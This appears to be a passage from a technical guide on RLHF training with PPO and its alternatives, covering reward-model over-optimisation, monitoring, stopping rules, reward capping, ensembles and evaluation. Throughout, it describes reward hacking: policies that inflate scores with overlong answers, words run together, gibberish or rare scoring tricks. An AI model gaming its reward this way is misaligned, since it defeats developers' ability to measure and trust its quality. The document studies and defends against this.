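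Lu and Jiang ran the broadest comparison, testing COVER and nine existing ways of combining objectives. On maths problems with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity, 19 of 30 runs showed interference, meaning that one objective fell well below its peak while another improved. The objective that fell was always accuracy. To check that this wasn't ordinary instability, they also trained a model on accuracy alone, which finished at 0.535, compared with 0.359 for the equally weighted sum. On a summarisation task, the summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, and their coverage of the source fell from 0.24 to 0.05.

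The covariance rule explained only some of these declines, because it predicts the effect of the next small update rather than the combined effect of hundreds. It correctly predicted the decline in helpfulness on an instruction-following task, where 42% of prompts had a negative covariance. On the maths and summarisation tasks almost no prompts did, but accuracy and coverage fell anyway.

COVER raises an objective's weight when its covariance with the update gets too low. At its best setting, final accuracy rose from 0.358 to 0.435, while the brevity score fell from 0.959 to 0.859. At that setting, COVER raised the accuracy weight at every step, to as much as 74% of the total, so a larger fixed weight might have done as well. COVER did not prevent the collapse in summarisation.

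The starting model mattered more than the choice among the ten methods. Of the 19 runs with interference, 18 started from one of two Qwen2.5 models, while on Qwen3-1.7B most methods improved all three objectives together. These experiments used REINFORCE and GRPO, without a value model, so interference rates may differ for PPO. Even so, a trade-off seen with only one SFT model may depend on that model and not just on the two reward models. The single-reward runs that weight averaging already requires are a useful control, because they show how high each score can go when it is the only one being optimized.

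## Detecting and limiting over-optimisation

PPO makes high-scoring responses more likely, including those that score well by mistake, whether the score comes from one reward model or several. Early in a run, the real improvements usually outweigh the mistakes. If training goes on long enough, the score often keeps rising while the responses get worse. A team can't detect this over-optimisation from the score alone, so it needs other measurements and a rule for when to stop.

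### Why the score becomes less reliable

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, attribute the problem mainly to two effects. The milder one is present from the first update. Suppose a score is the true quality of a response plus an independent random error, and both are normally distributed. A high score is then partly luck. For each extra point of score, average quality rises by

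Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If quality has a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of 0.5, quality rises by an average of 0.67 points for each one-point rise in the score. Quality improves less than the score suggests, but it never falls.

Quality falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as training continues. The reward model learned from an earlier model's responses, and after thousands of updates the policy may write quite differently. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were better throughout the training pairs, the reward model may score longer answers higher at any length. PPO then lengthens the responses well past the point where this helps. The reward model's weights are fixed, so nothing corrects the error, and every new batch reinforces the longer responses.

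### The 2022 curve

Collecting enough human labels to measure this decline would be very expensive, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from the InstructGPT work. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. They ran PPO on GPT-3 policies against the smaller models, mostly without a KL penalty, and used the gold model to track true quality.

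The gold score rose and then fell, following the curve

R(d) = d·(α − β·log d), where d = √KL(policy‖SFT model)

R is the gain in gold score over the SFT model, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. This β is not the penalty coefficient, so b stands for it below. Setting the derivative, α − b·log d − b, to zero gives the position and height of the peak:

d* = exp(α/b − 1) and R(d*) = b·d*

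With u = d/d*, the gain as a share of the peak gain is u·(1 − log u), whatever the constants are. The table compares this with the quadratic curve d·(α − b·d), which Gao and colleagues used for best-of-N sampling. The share for that curve is u·(2 − u).

| KL, relative to KL at the peak | Share of peak gain, logarithmic curve | Share of peak gain, quadratic curve |
|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 85% | 75% |
| ½ | 95% | 91% |
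| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 92% | 83% |
| 4 | 61% | 0% |

On both curves, stopping at half the peak's KL loses less quality than stopping at double. Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. A run that peaks at step 1,000 would therefore return to the SFT model's quality by about step 2,700 on the logarithmic curve, or step 2,000 on the quadratic one.

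The curve is much less useful for predicting where the peak will be. If α is 1, the gold score peaks at a KL of 20 nats when b is 0.4 and at 41 nats when b is 0.35, so an error of one-eighth in b doubles the recommended KL. A team using a downloaded reward model also has no gold scores, so it would have to fit the curve to a judge's win rates from a pilot run.

With larger reward models, b was smaller and α hardly changed, so the gold score peaked later and higher. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL. It only made the policy settle earlier, much like stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their hyperparameters.

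### Newer tests of its claims

The 2022 experiments used GPT-3 models, but their main finding still holds for many newer models. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran ordinary PPO on four base models with a dataset of assistant conversations. Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B all over-optimised, but Qwen3-4B improved gradually with no sign of collapse. *APLOT* (2025), which proposes a way to train reward models, tested several existing kinds of reward model using best-of-N sampling from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With some of these reward models, the gold score levelled off or fell beyond a KL of only 2 nats, which corresponds to picking the best of about 19 responses.

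The shape of the curve is less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the logarithmic curve to GPT-4 win rates for methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d did about as well. The two curves in the table differ most after the peak, so it is risky to rely on the gentler decline.

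Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model of the problem, the gain can't exceed

σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL from the starting policy, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes roughly log(pM), the preference data contain too little information for further optimisation to help.

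They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). With noise-free labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score. For the smallest reward model, a curve in log M explained 99.0%, against 99.2% for √(log M), so the exact formula is uncertain, but the peak score clearly grows slowly with more data. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), increasing the data tenfold, from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons, raises the gain by only about 11%.

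The formula doesn't give a KL limit for PPO. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled responses, and PPO uses far more KL than best-of-N for the same gain.

A limit from one PPO run may not suit another either. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, trained Pythia models with the 2024 summarisation recipe, but used RLOO instead of PPO and, in most runs, replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for unpredictable output. KL values that did little harm at 1 and 6.9 billion parameters came with severe over-optimisation at 2.8 billion. This doesn't necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues' 2022 finding that policy size hardly matters, because they kept the same reward model across policy sizes, whereas the summarisation recipe trains a new one for each size. Çağatan and Akgün ran only one seed per configuration, so the 2.8-billion-parameter result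 might be partly bad luck.

### What over-optimised text looks like

In the 2024 reproduction by Huang and colleagues, two PPO runs with 1-billion-parameter models failed, reaching KL values of about 50 and 85. GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time, even though these runs had higher values of the penalised training objective. The policy had learned to run words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

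The KL penalty was active in both runs, at β = 0.05. At a KL of 85, it subtracted 0.05 × 85 = 4.25 points from the reward model's score. The objective could rise only if the score rose by more than 4.25 points, which is about 2.6 times the standard deviation of a 1-billion-parameter reward model's scores on its validation data. The reward model overrated this text by enough to outweigh the penalty. A KL of 85 is extreme for summaries of at most 53 tokens. It averages at least 1.6 nats per token, so a typical sampled token was about five times as likely under the policy as under the SFT model.

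A weaker penalty can make the model produce nonsense. *SALSA* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2024) trained three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters with PPO, using a penalty coefficient of β = 0.2 because it gave the highest win rate. When β was lowered to 0.01, PPO produced gibberish. The evidence is a single printed response, and the paper doesn't report how often this happened or give results for values of β in between. It also describes 0.2 as the initial coefficient, so β may have changed during the run.

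β = 0.2 was safe in these runs, but it was not very useful. Counting ties as half a win, the two 7-billion-parameter PPO policies beat their own SFT models in only 50.4% to 51.6% of comparisons on three benchmarks. The absence of gibberish is therefore a poor test of whether β is well chosen.

### What to watch during a run

The reward model's score and the KL are available at every batch. Response length and repetition take very little compute to measure. A simple measure of repetition is the share of three-word sequences that have already appeared in the same response. Logging average word length as well helps catch summaries with no spaces, which a repetition measure would miss.

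Win rates take more computation to measure. An AI judge other than the reward model compares responses from the current policy with responses from the SFT model on a fixed set of prompts. Fu and colleagues did this ten times per epoch with 256 prompts, and showed the judge each pair in both orders because judges can favour one position. This required 5,120 judgements per epoch.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | What to do |
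|---|---|---|
| Score and win rate both rise, KL rises slowly | Real improvement | Continue |
| Score rises, win rate falls | Over-optimisation | Return to an earlier checkpoint |
| Score, length and win rate all rise | Real improvement, or a reward model and judge that both favour length | Compare responses of similar length |
| KL rises quickly, score hardly changes | Updates too large, or a penalty that isn't working | Check the learning rate and the per-token penalties |
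| Length falls towards zero | Short responses avoid most of the KL penalty | Lower β and check the reference model |
| Repetition or word length jumps | The reward model scores malformed text too highly | Read the highest-scoring responses |
| Score and win rate both collapse | Unstable training, often after over-optimisation | Restart from before the decline and check the value loss |

Chegini and colleagues found that responses shrank to zero length with their own method, which uses the average of two SFT models as the reference. The policy starts from one of those two models, so its KL from the reference is above zero from the first batch, and shorter responses reduce the penalty. With the usual reference model, KL starts at zero, so responses are less likely to shrink this way.

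The last row of the table shows Gemma2-9B in Fu and colleagues' experiments. From about step 1,500 to step 2,500, its score rose while its win rate fell. The score then collapsed too and the win rate fell to zero, so a team watching only the score would have noticed the problem about a thousand steps late.

A new error may barely change the averages while it is rare. If 2% of responses contain a trick that earns 5 extra points, the average score rises by only 0.1. Reading the 20 highest-scoring responses and the 20 with the largest KL at each checkpoint would probably reveal the trick much sooner than watching the averages.

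### When to stop

With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±6 points, so a fall from 65% to 60% between two checkpoints may be noise. A reasonable rule is to stop when the win rate has been clearly below its best value for two checkpoints in a row, and keep the best checkpoint. If several checkpoints are about equally good, the earliest is the safest choice, because the win-rate curve is flat near its peak and KL is still low at that checkpoint.

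Fu and colleagues suggest stopping when the training reward levels off, a signal that takes less work to measure. Their evidence comes mainly from runs with a reward they had reshaped to level off. With the ordinary reward, the score kept rising while the win rate fell, so a team waiting for a plateau would have stopped far too late.

A step limit copied from someone else's run is also a poor rule. In the same experiments, over-optimisation began after about 10,000 steps for Gemma2-2B and about 1,500 for Gemma2-9B, with different learning rates for the two models. A KL limit is somewhat better if it comes from a pilot run with the same reward model, SFT model and response length.

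Early stopping adds only the work of judging and needs no change to PPO. However, the result depends on everything that affects the speed of training, such as the learning rate and the seed. Another team would need the stopping rule, not just the step where the first team stopped, because its own run may peak earlier or later.

### Raising β

With a larger β, the policy settles at a lower KL, so the stopping time matters less. In one of Fu and colleagues' comparisons, raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the score but improved the win rate.

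The penalty can also reduce quality a lot. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the gold-model experiment with open models and flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between people. With a single reward model, they needed β = 0.2 to eliminate over-optimisation, and the final gold score was clearly lower than with a smaller β.

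Removing the KL penalty is still worse in most cases. In Çağatan and Akgün's summarisation runs, training with the penalty was stable at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. When an entropy bonus replaced the penalty, every model size over-optimised at that rate. At 2.8 billion parameters, even a PPO-style clipping range of 0.0001 did not prevent this. Unlike a KL penalty, an entropy bonus does not pull the policy back towards the SFT model.

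A KL penalty can't fully protect against rare but enormous scoring errors. Suppose the SFT model gives a nonsense response a probability of one in a million and the reward model mistakenly scores it 1,000. Raising its probability to 1% adds 10 points to the average score but only 0.08 nats to the KL. No ordinary β would prevent this, but capping the score would.

### Limiting the reward

Fu and colleagues tested several ways of limiting the reward in PPO on Gemma2-2B, with β = 0.005 and a reward model that ranked about 70% of test pairs correctly. In their main comparison, DeepSeek-V3 compared responses from the checkpoint after one epoch with the SFT model's responses on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions. The win rates below are corrected for length.

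| Reward given to PPO | Win rate against the SFT model | Average response length |
|---|---|---|
| None (the SFT model itself) | 50.0% | 899 |
| Unmodified score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Score standardised with a running mean and standard deviation | 0.0% | 3,183 |
| Score clipped to within one running standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Score from a reward model trained to separate quality from length | 0.0% | 3,672 |
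| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Sigmoid of the lead over SFT responses | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Clipping probably failed because its upper limit depended on the running mean, which rose as the policy found higher scores. A fixed limit did help in a separate test, where Fu and colleagues capped scores at 5. The reward model designed to ignore length led to the longest responses, so length still needs monitoring even with such a model.

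Their preferred method, Preference as Reward, gives PPO

r′ = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y_SFT))

averaged over several SFT responses to the same prompt, although one is enough. Because of the Bradley–Terry formula, r′ is the probability that the reward model would prefer the policy's response to the SFT model's. Increasing the lead from 0 to 2 points adds 0.38 to the reward, but increasing it from 5 to 7 adds only 0.006. PPO therefore has little reason to pursue very high scores, which are the ones most likely to be wrong.

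A reward between 0 and 1 also limits how far the optimal policy can move from the SFT model. At the optimum, the penalty β·KL can't exceed 1, because otherwise staying at the SFT model would score higher. The KL is therefore at most 20 nats at β = 0.05 and 200 nats at β = 0.005. A team that adopts this reward has to choose β again because the reward scale has changed.

The benefit is smaller than the table suggests, because the table compares the last checkpoints of runs with a very weak penalty. A team with a sensible stopping rule would never have kept the policy with a 0.1% win rate. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. Its main advantage is that the policy stays good for longer during training, so the stopping time matters less. The method adds little computation, since the team can sample and score the SFT responses once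 before training.

### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same quality. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same data with different seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores:

- the mean
- the minimum
- the mean minus λ times the variance

The next table shows how they treat two responses, with λ = 0.5.

| Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
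|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 6.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

One reward model has probably overrated the second response. The mean still ranks it higher, while the other two rules favour the response on which the models agree.

In PPO runs with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, the minimum and the variance rule reduced over-optimisation without a penalty but did not eliminate it. With a penalty of β = 0.01, they prevented it with no notable loss of quality. Preventing it with a single reward model took a penalty 20 times as strong. The evidence is reasonably good because the main comparison used three PPO seeds, but the gold model was itself a reward model and may share errors with the ensemble that people would notice.

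An ensemble does not protect against errors that all its members share. Shared errors are likely when the members start from the same base model and train on the same preference pairs. Mixing published reward models from different families might help, but the team has to standardise their scores first. Otherwise, the ensemble's minimum score may nearly always come from the model whose scores are lowest on average.

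By the earlier estimates, four extra reward models of 7 billion parameters add 56 GB of weights and about 14% to the arithmetic of PPO. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces both by giving one shared network several output layers and taking the minimum of their scores. Averaging the weights of several reward models into one network requires no more memory or arithmetic during PPO than a single reward model. When Fu and colleagues averaged five models this way, the resulting policy had a win rate of 60.7% in the comparison above. Both methods make it more likely that the members share errors or that their differences disappear, so they may protect less well than five separate models.

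### Retraining the reward model

The most direct remedy is to collect new preferences on the policy's current responses and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. If k rounds each cover an equal part of the distance d, and α and b stay the same, the gain is

R(d) = d·(α − b·log d + b·log k)

With k rounds, the peak is k times as far away and k times as high, so four rounds would give four times the gain of one. They expected this relationship to fail beyond some number of rounds.

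*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four rounds of PPO, with eight seeds for nearly every method. The policy had 410 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled responses to 1,000 instructions per round. After one round, the gold score fell below zero once KL passed about 200. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at high KL, but most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation always remained. These results don't test the formula directly, because the most successful runs restarted from the SFT model each round instead of moving further from it.

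Training each reward model on the pairs from all rounds worked much better than using only the newest pairs or a fixed-size sample. Restarting PPO from the SFT model was much safer than continuing from the previous policy. Continued policies over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. A better reward model therefore may not repair a policy that has already collapsed, so a team should keep its earlier checkpoints.

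### Fixed or updated?

Retraining the reward model requires new preferences in every round and another PPO run after each, which is expensive for a team that chose a ready-made reward model to avoid collecting labels. An AI judge could supply the preferences, but it would then be too closely tied to the reward model to detect over-optimisation independently. Training on the old and new pairs together also requires the original preference data, and some publishers release only the weights.

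Updating the reward model also makes a result much harder to reproduce. The pairs in the second round come from the first policy, which depends on the seed, so two teams that follow the same procedure end up with different reward models and different objectives. To repeat the later rounds exactly, another team needs the labelled pairs, the reward model's weights and the starting policy for each round. Reward scores from different rounds are not comparable, so only an outside judge can show whether the policy is still improving.

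A fixed reward model avoids these problems, so it is better for reproducing a result or comparing algorithms, as long as the run stops while the scores are still reliable. Updating the reward model makes sense when quality matters more than repeatability and the judge's win rate peaks before the policy is good enough. In that case, freezing the reward model within each round and publishing every version preserves much of the advantage of a fixed one.

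## Evaluating the result and comparing PPO with other methods

Once a run has stopped, the team has to show that the policy is better than the SFT model it started from. A higher average score from the training reward model shows only that PPO worked as an optimiser, which is enough for some purposes, such as comparing training speed. *OPPO* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) sped up PPO by starting to score responses before the policy had finished writing them. On Stack Exchange questions, this version reached a score of 4.17 in 2,300 minutes, compared with 4,300 minutes for the standard software. Both versions maximised the same score, so it is a fair measure of speed, but it isn't evidence that the answers improved.

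The training reward model can also favour one method over another. *RLHF in an SFT Way* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO with a method that weights SFT examples by their reward scores, and used the same reward model to evaluate both. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the weighting method scored higher than DPO from both starting points tested. GPT-4o, used as a separate judge, rated DPO slightly higher.

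### A fair comparison with the SFT model

The test prompts should not have been used in SFT, in PPO or in the checks for deciding when to stop training. Both models should answer them with the same temperature, length limit and system message.

The judge should have as little as possible in common with the reward model. Using a different model is not always enough. For example, a reward model trained on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, will probably share some preferences with a GPT-4 judge because the dataset contains GPT-4's ratings. Having people judge a hundred or so of the same pairs shows whether the AI judge agrees with them.

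Du and colleagues present every pair of responses in both orders to cancel out any preference for one position. They count a win only if a model wins both times, or wins once and ties once. If each model wins once, they count the pair as a tie. A judge that always picked the first response would therefore produce only ties.

### What a win rate can show

Suppose the judge prefers the PPO policy on 120 of 200 prompts, a win rate of 60%. The usual 95% interval is

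p ± 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.60 ± 1.96·√(0.60 × 0.40/200) = 0.60 ± 0.068

or about 53% to 67%. This is good evidence that the judge would prefer this policy to this SFT model on similar prompts. Narrowing the interval to ±3 points would take about 1,000 prompts.

Judging two PPO policies directly against each other is usually better than comparing their separate win rates against the SFT model, which is less precise. If one policy wins 60% of comparisons with the SFT model and the other wins 55%, each on its own 200 prompts, the interval for the 5-point difference is about ±10 points.

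The ±7 points don't include the variation from rerunning PPO with another seed. Suppose three seeds give win rates of 60%, 52% and 65%, each on 200 prompts. The mean is 59%, but the 95% interval for the average over seeds runs from about 43% to 75%, because three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. The standard deviation between runs is 6.6 points. Using only 200 prompts would by itself produce a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, and since variances add, differences between seeds would account for about 5.6. Testing each policy on 2,000 prompts would therefore narrow the interval only slightly, and training more seeds would help much more.

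### Length and lost abilities

A policy can win by writing longer answers. Suppose the policy's response is much longer on 150 of the 200 prompts, where it wins 66% of the time, and about the same length on the other 50, where it wins 42%. The overall win rate is 60%. The 42% has an interval of about ±14 points, so it doesn't show that the policy is worse, but it removes most of the evidence that the policy is better.

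AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a statistical model to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. This correction matters for the results in *Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025). Zhang, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on a large instruction dataset plus 9,000 answers written by GPT-4, then ran PPO. The table gives win rates against a fixed set of reference answers.

| Model | Ordinary win rate, SFT | Ordinary win rate, PPO | Length-controlled, SFT | Length-controlled, PPO |
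|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 16.2% | 21.2% | 22.6% | 21.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.3% | 23.5% | 19.7% | 19.2% |

PPO appears to improve both models considerably, but the gain disappears after controlling for response length. Part of the gain remained in the experiment without the GPT-4 answers. Mistral's ordinary win rate rose from 4.6% to 13.2%, and its length-controlled win rate rose from 9.0% to 12.5%.

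Chat comparisons can also miss abilities that training has damaged. When Du and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with DPO on UltraFeedback, its score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks rose from 29.3% to 53.1%, but its grade-school maths score fell from 86.1% to 74.5% and its coding score fell from 64.6% to 33.5%. The coding drop is so large that part of it may come from a change in how the model formats its code. Reading the failed answers would show whether it does.

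Longer SFT can do similar damage. When Zhang and colleagues extended SFT on Mistral-7B from two epochs to six, the length-controlled win rate rose from 9.0% to 9.8%, but maths accuracy fell from 46.5% to 29.0%. To tell which stage caused a loss, a team needs to run the same tests of maths, coding, factual knowledge and refusals on the pre-trained model, the SFT model and the PPO policy.

### Choosing the checkpoint on separate data

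Picking the best of several checkpoints on the test prompts inflates a win rate just as it inflates a Pareto front. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true win rate of 55% and the team measures each on 200 prompts. If the errors are independent, the highest of the ten results will be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average, so the team will report about 60%. The bias is smaller, but still present, when neighbouring checkpoints give similar answers to the same prompts. Trying several values of β and reporting the best has the same effect.

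Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, avoided this bias in their maths experiments. They picked each run's checkpoint by its accuracy on 500 held-out problems, then tested it on five other benchmarks. For agents that complete tasks in a computer terminal, they reported the checkpoint at step 200 of every run instead of selecting one by its score.

### What other methods remove from PPO

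A well-measured improvement over SFT does not show that PPO was the best second stage. Each of the main alternatives leaves out part of PPO.

| Method | What it removes from PPO | Networks needed in training |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | – | Policy, reference, reward, value |
| DPO | Reward model, value model and sampling | Policy, reference |
| Best-of-n | All training of the policy | None |
| RLOO | Value model | Policy, reference, reward |
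| GRPO | Value model | Policy, reference, reward |

**DPO.** Direct preference optimisation starts from the formula for the optimal policy q. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β·log(q(y|x)/ρ(y|x)) + β·log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two responses' scores, so the Z(x) term cancels. Putting the policy π in place of q turns the reward model's loss into a loss for the policy:

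L = −log σ( β·log(π(chosen)/ρ(chosen)) − β·log(π(rejected)/ρ(rejected)) )

Training then resembles SFT on pairs. The team can use a ready-made reward model only to create the training data, by ranking pairs of responses.

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. It starts at 0.69. If training makes the chosen response 148 times less likely (a log-ratio of −5) and the rejected one 3.3 million times less likely (−15), the loss at β = 0.1 falls to 0.31, even though the model has become much less likely to give the chosen response. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may not appear in the data. PPO would sample such responses and score them.

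**Best-of-n.** Picking the highest-scoring of n responses gives a KL from the SFT model of about log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.8 nats for n = 16, which limits how far this method can exploit errors in the reward model. In the units of the earlier compute estimate, writing and scoring 16 responses takes 32 units for each answer instead of 1. A PPO run with a million rollouts takes about 29 million units, which equals the extra compute for about 940,000 best-of-16 answers of similar length. Best-of-n therefore takes less compute for a small service or a test of the reward model, and PPO takes less for a heavily used model.

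**RLOO and GRPO.** REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) differ in how they compare the scores of responses to the same prompt. RLOO subtracts the average score of the other responses. GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by its standard deviation:

RLOO: Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean of the other scores

GRPO: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of all scores) / (standard deviation of all scores)

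| Score | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.67 | −1.07 |
| 2 | −1.33 | −0.53 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 1.60 |

If the gaps between the scores were 100 times smaller, the RLOO advantages would also be 100 times smaller, but the GRPO advantages would stay the same because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores. This division can amplify noise in a learned reward model's scores, so RLOO is the safer choice for this recipe. The Dr. GRPO variant omits the division, so its advantages equal RLOO's up to a constant factor.

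Both methods give every token in a response the same advantage, so they can't credit one good sentence and penalise the next. They also cover fewer prompts per batch. With 512 rollouts and eight responses per prompt, they cover 64 prompts, whereas PPO can use 512.

### The comparisons from 2024

Two studies from 2024 are still among the usual references for comparing PPO with DPO. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues) found that PPO beat DPO on dialogue and competitive programming when it was run with large batches, normalised advantages and a slowly updated reference model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues) compared the two methods on the same preference data and found PPO ahead by up to 2.5 points in maths and 1.2 points in general tasks. Better preference data had a larger effect, improving instruction following and truthfulness by up to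 8 points.

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues argued that PPO was more complicated than necessary for language models. On Reddit summarization with a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, RLOO with four responses per prompt won about 78% of comparisons with the reference summaries, while PPO won about 68% and DPO about 67%.

These results are compatible if sampling new responses matters more than having a value model, because RLOO and PPO both sample and DPO doesn't. The PPO baseline may also have been weak. Huang and colleagues reached almost 80% with PPO on the same task and model size, but they used GPT-3.5 as the judge, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

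### Self-Rewarding PPO

Zhang and colleagues keep PPO but replace the reward model with a comparison of two frozen language models:

r(x,y) = log( π_SFT(y|x) / π_base(y|x) )

The reward is positive for responses that SFT made more likely and negative for those it made less likely. The reward needs no preference data, and another team can reproduce it exactly from the two checkpoints.

The formula for the optimum shows what this reward does. If the reference model is the SFT model, as is usual, the optimal policy is proportional to

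π_SFT(y|x) · (π_SFT(y|x) / π_base(y|x))^(1/β)

If SFT doubled the probability of a response, the optimum multiplies its weight by another 2⁵ = 32 at β = 0.2 and by another 2² = 4 at β = 0.5. PPO therefore pushes the model further in the direction SFT moved it, on new prompts as well as old ones, and strengthens any bad habits SFT taught. Zhang and colleagues accordingly warn that the reward works less well after poor or overfitted SFT, or with a small base model.

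The main experiment used Tülu 2 data for fine-tuning and UltraFeedback prompts for PPO. PPO raised Mistral-7B's average score over four kinds of task from 30.0 to 32.4, whereas four more epochs of SFT lowered it to 24.2. The Llama 3 8B experiments also included PPO with a downloaded reward model, which is the recipe described here. The table gives the share of instructions followed on IFEval, where a program checks requirements such as a word limit.

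| Training of Llama 3 8B | Instructions followed (loose scoring) |
|---|---|
| SFT, two epochs | 28.4% |
| SFT, extended | 34.8% |
| SFT, then PPO with a downloaded reward model | 31.1% |
| SFT, then Self-Rewarding PPO | 41.5% |

PPO with the downloaded reward model helped less than further SFT did, but this is only one reward model on one benchmark, and the strength of the KL penalty may explain part of the gap. The settings include KL coefficients of 0.2 and 0.5. Log-ratios summed over a whole response can reach tens of nats, while reward model scores often span a much narrower range. If both runs used the same coefficient, the penalty would have kept the policy trained with the downloaded reward model much closer to the SFT model.

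### PPO and GRPO in 2026

Recent comparisons mostly use rewards that a program can check. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems with GRPO and with VC-PPO, a version of PPO that trains the value model before it starts updating the policy. Each method ran for 200 steps, with 128 problems per step and eight responses per problem. The table shows average accuracy on six maths benchmarks.

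| Method | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.22 | 50.16 | 49.50 | 49.96 |
| VC-PPO | 50.39 | 51.23 | 50.93 | 50.85 |

VC-PPO's mean score is 0.89 points higher than GRPO's, with a 95% interval over seeds from about −0.05 to 1.83. VC-PPO is probably slightly better in this set-up, but three seeds are too few to be sure. The gap was 0.17 on the first seed alone, and it would be 1.73 between GRPO's worst run and VC-PPO's best. About two-fifths of the mean difference comes from a single benchmark of 40 problems, on which VC-PPO solved on average about one more than GRPO. Shan and colleagues estimate that VC-PPO also took about twice as much computation, so the two methods were compared at equal numbers of steps but not at equal computation. RLOO scored 49.93 in its only run.

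Wei and colleagues explain why such comparisons can favor either method. They varied the number of responses per update and how much PPO relied on its value model (often called a critic).

| Task | Smaller batches | Larger batches |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, three seeds | Best PPO version ahead by 1.9 to 2.7 points with 4 or 16 responses | GRPO level or ahead with 1,024 or 4,096 |
| Terminal tasks, one seed | PPO ahead by up to 5.9 points with 128 or 512 responses | All within 0.6 points with 2,048 |

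Their explanation concerns the direction of the update. Let c be the cosine of the angle between a method's average gradient estimate and the true gradient, so that 1 means perfect agreement. Let ν be the noise in the estimate relative to its size. With B responses per update, the expected cosine is roughly

c / √(1 + ν/B)

A larger batch reduces the effect of noise but can't raise the cosine above c. PPO's value model reduces ν, but its wrong predictions also reduce c. For example, PPO might have c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 400.

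| Responses per update | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 433 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 4,096 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

PPO is better for batches of fewer than about 433 responses, and GRPO is better for larger ones. Wei and colleagues measured these quantities in simulated control tasks, not in language models. The formula predicted the cosines closely in those tasks. Longer episodes were noisier, which moved the crossover to larger batches.

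The choice also depends on the compute available. On the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 responses per update matched GRPO with 512 and used 91 GPU hours instead of 342. With 2,048 responses, GRPO matched PPO using 18% to 29% fewer GPU hours. But PPO's value model was given the reference solution or the tests that graded the task. PPO would not have that advantage in this recipe, because open-ended questions scored by a reward model usually have neither.

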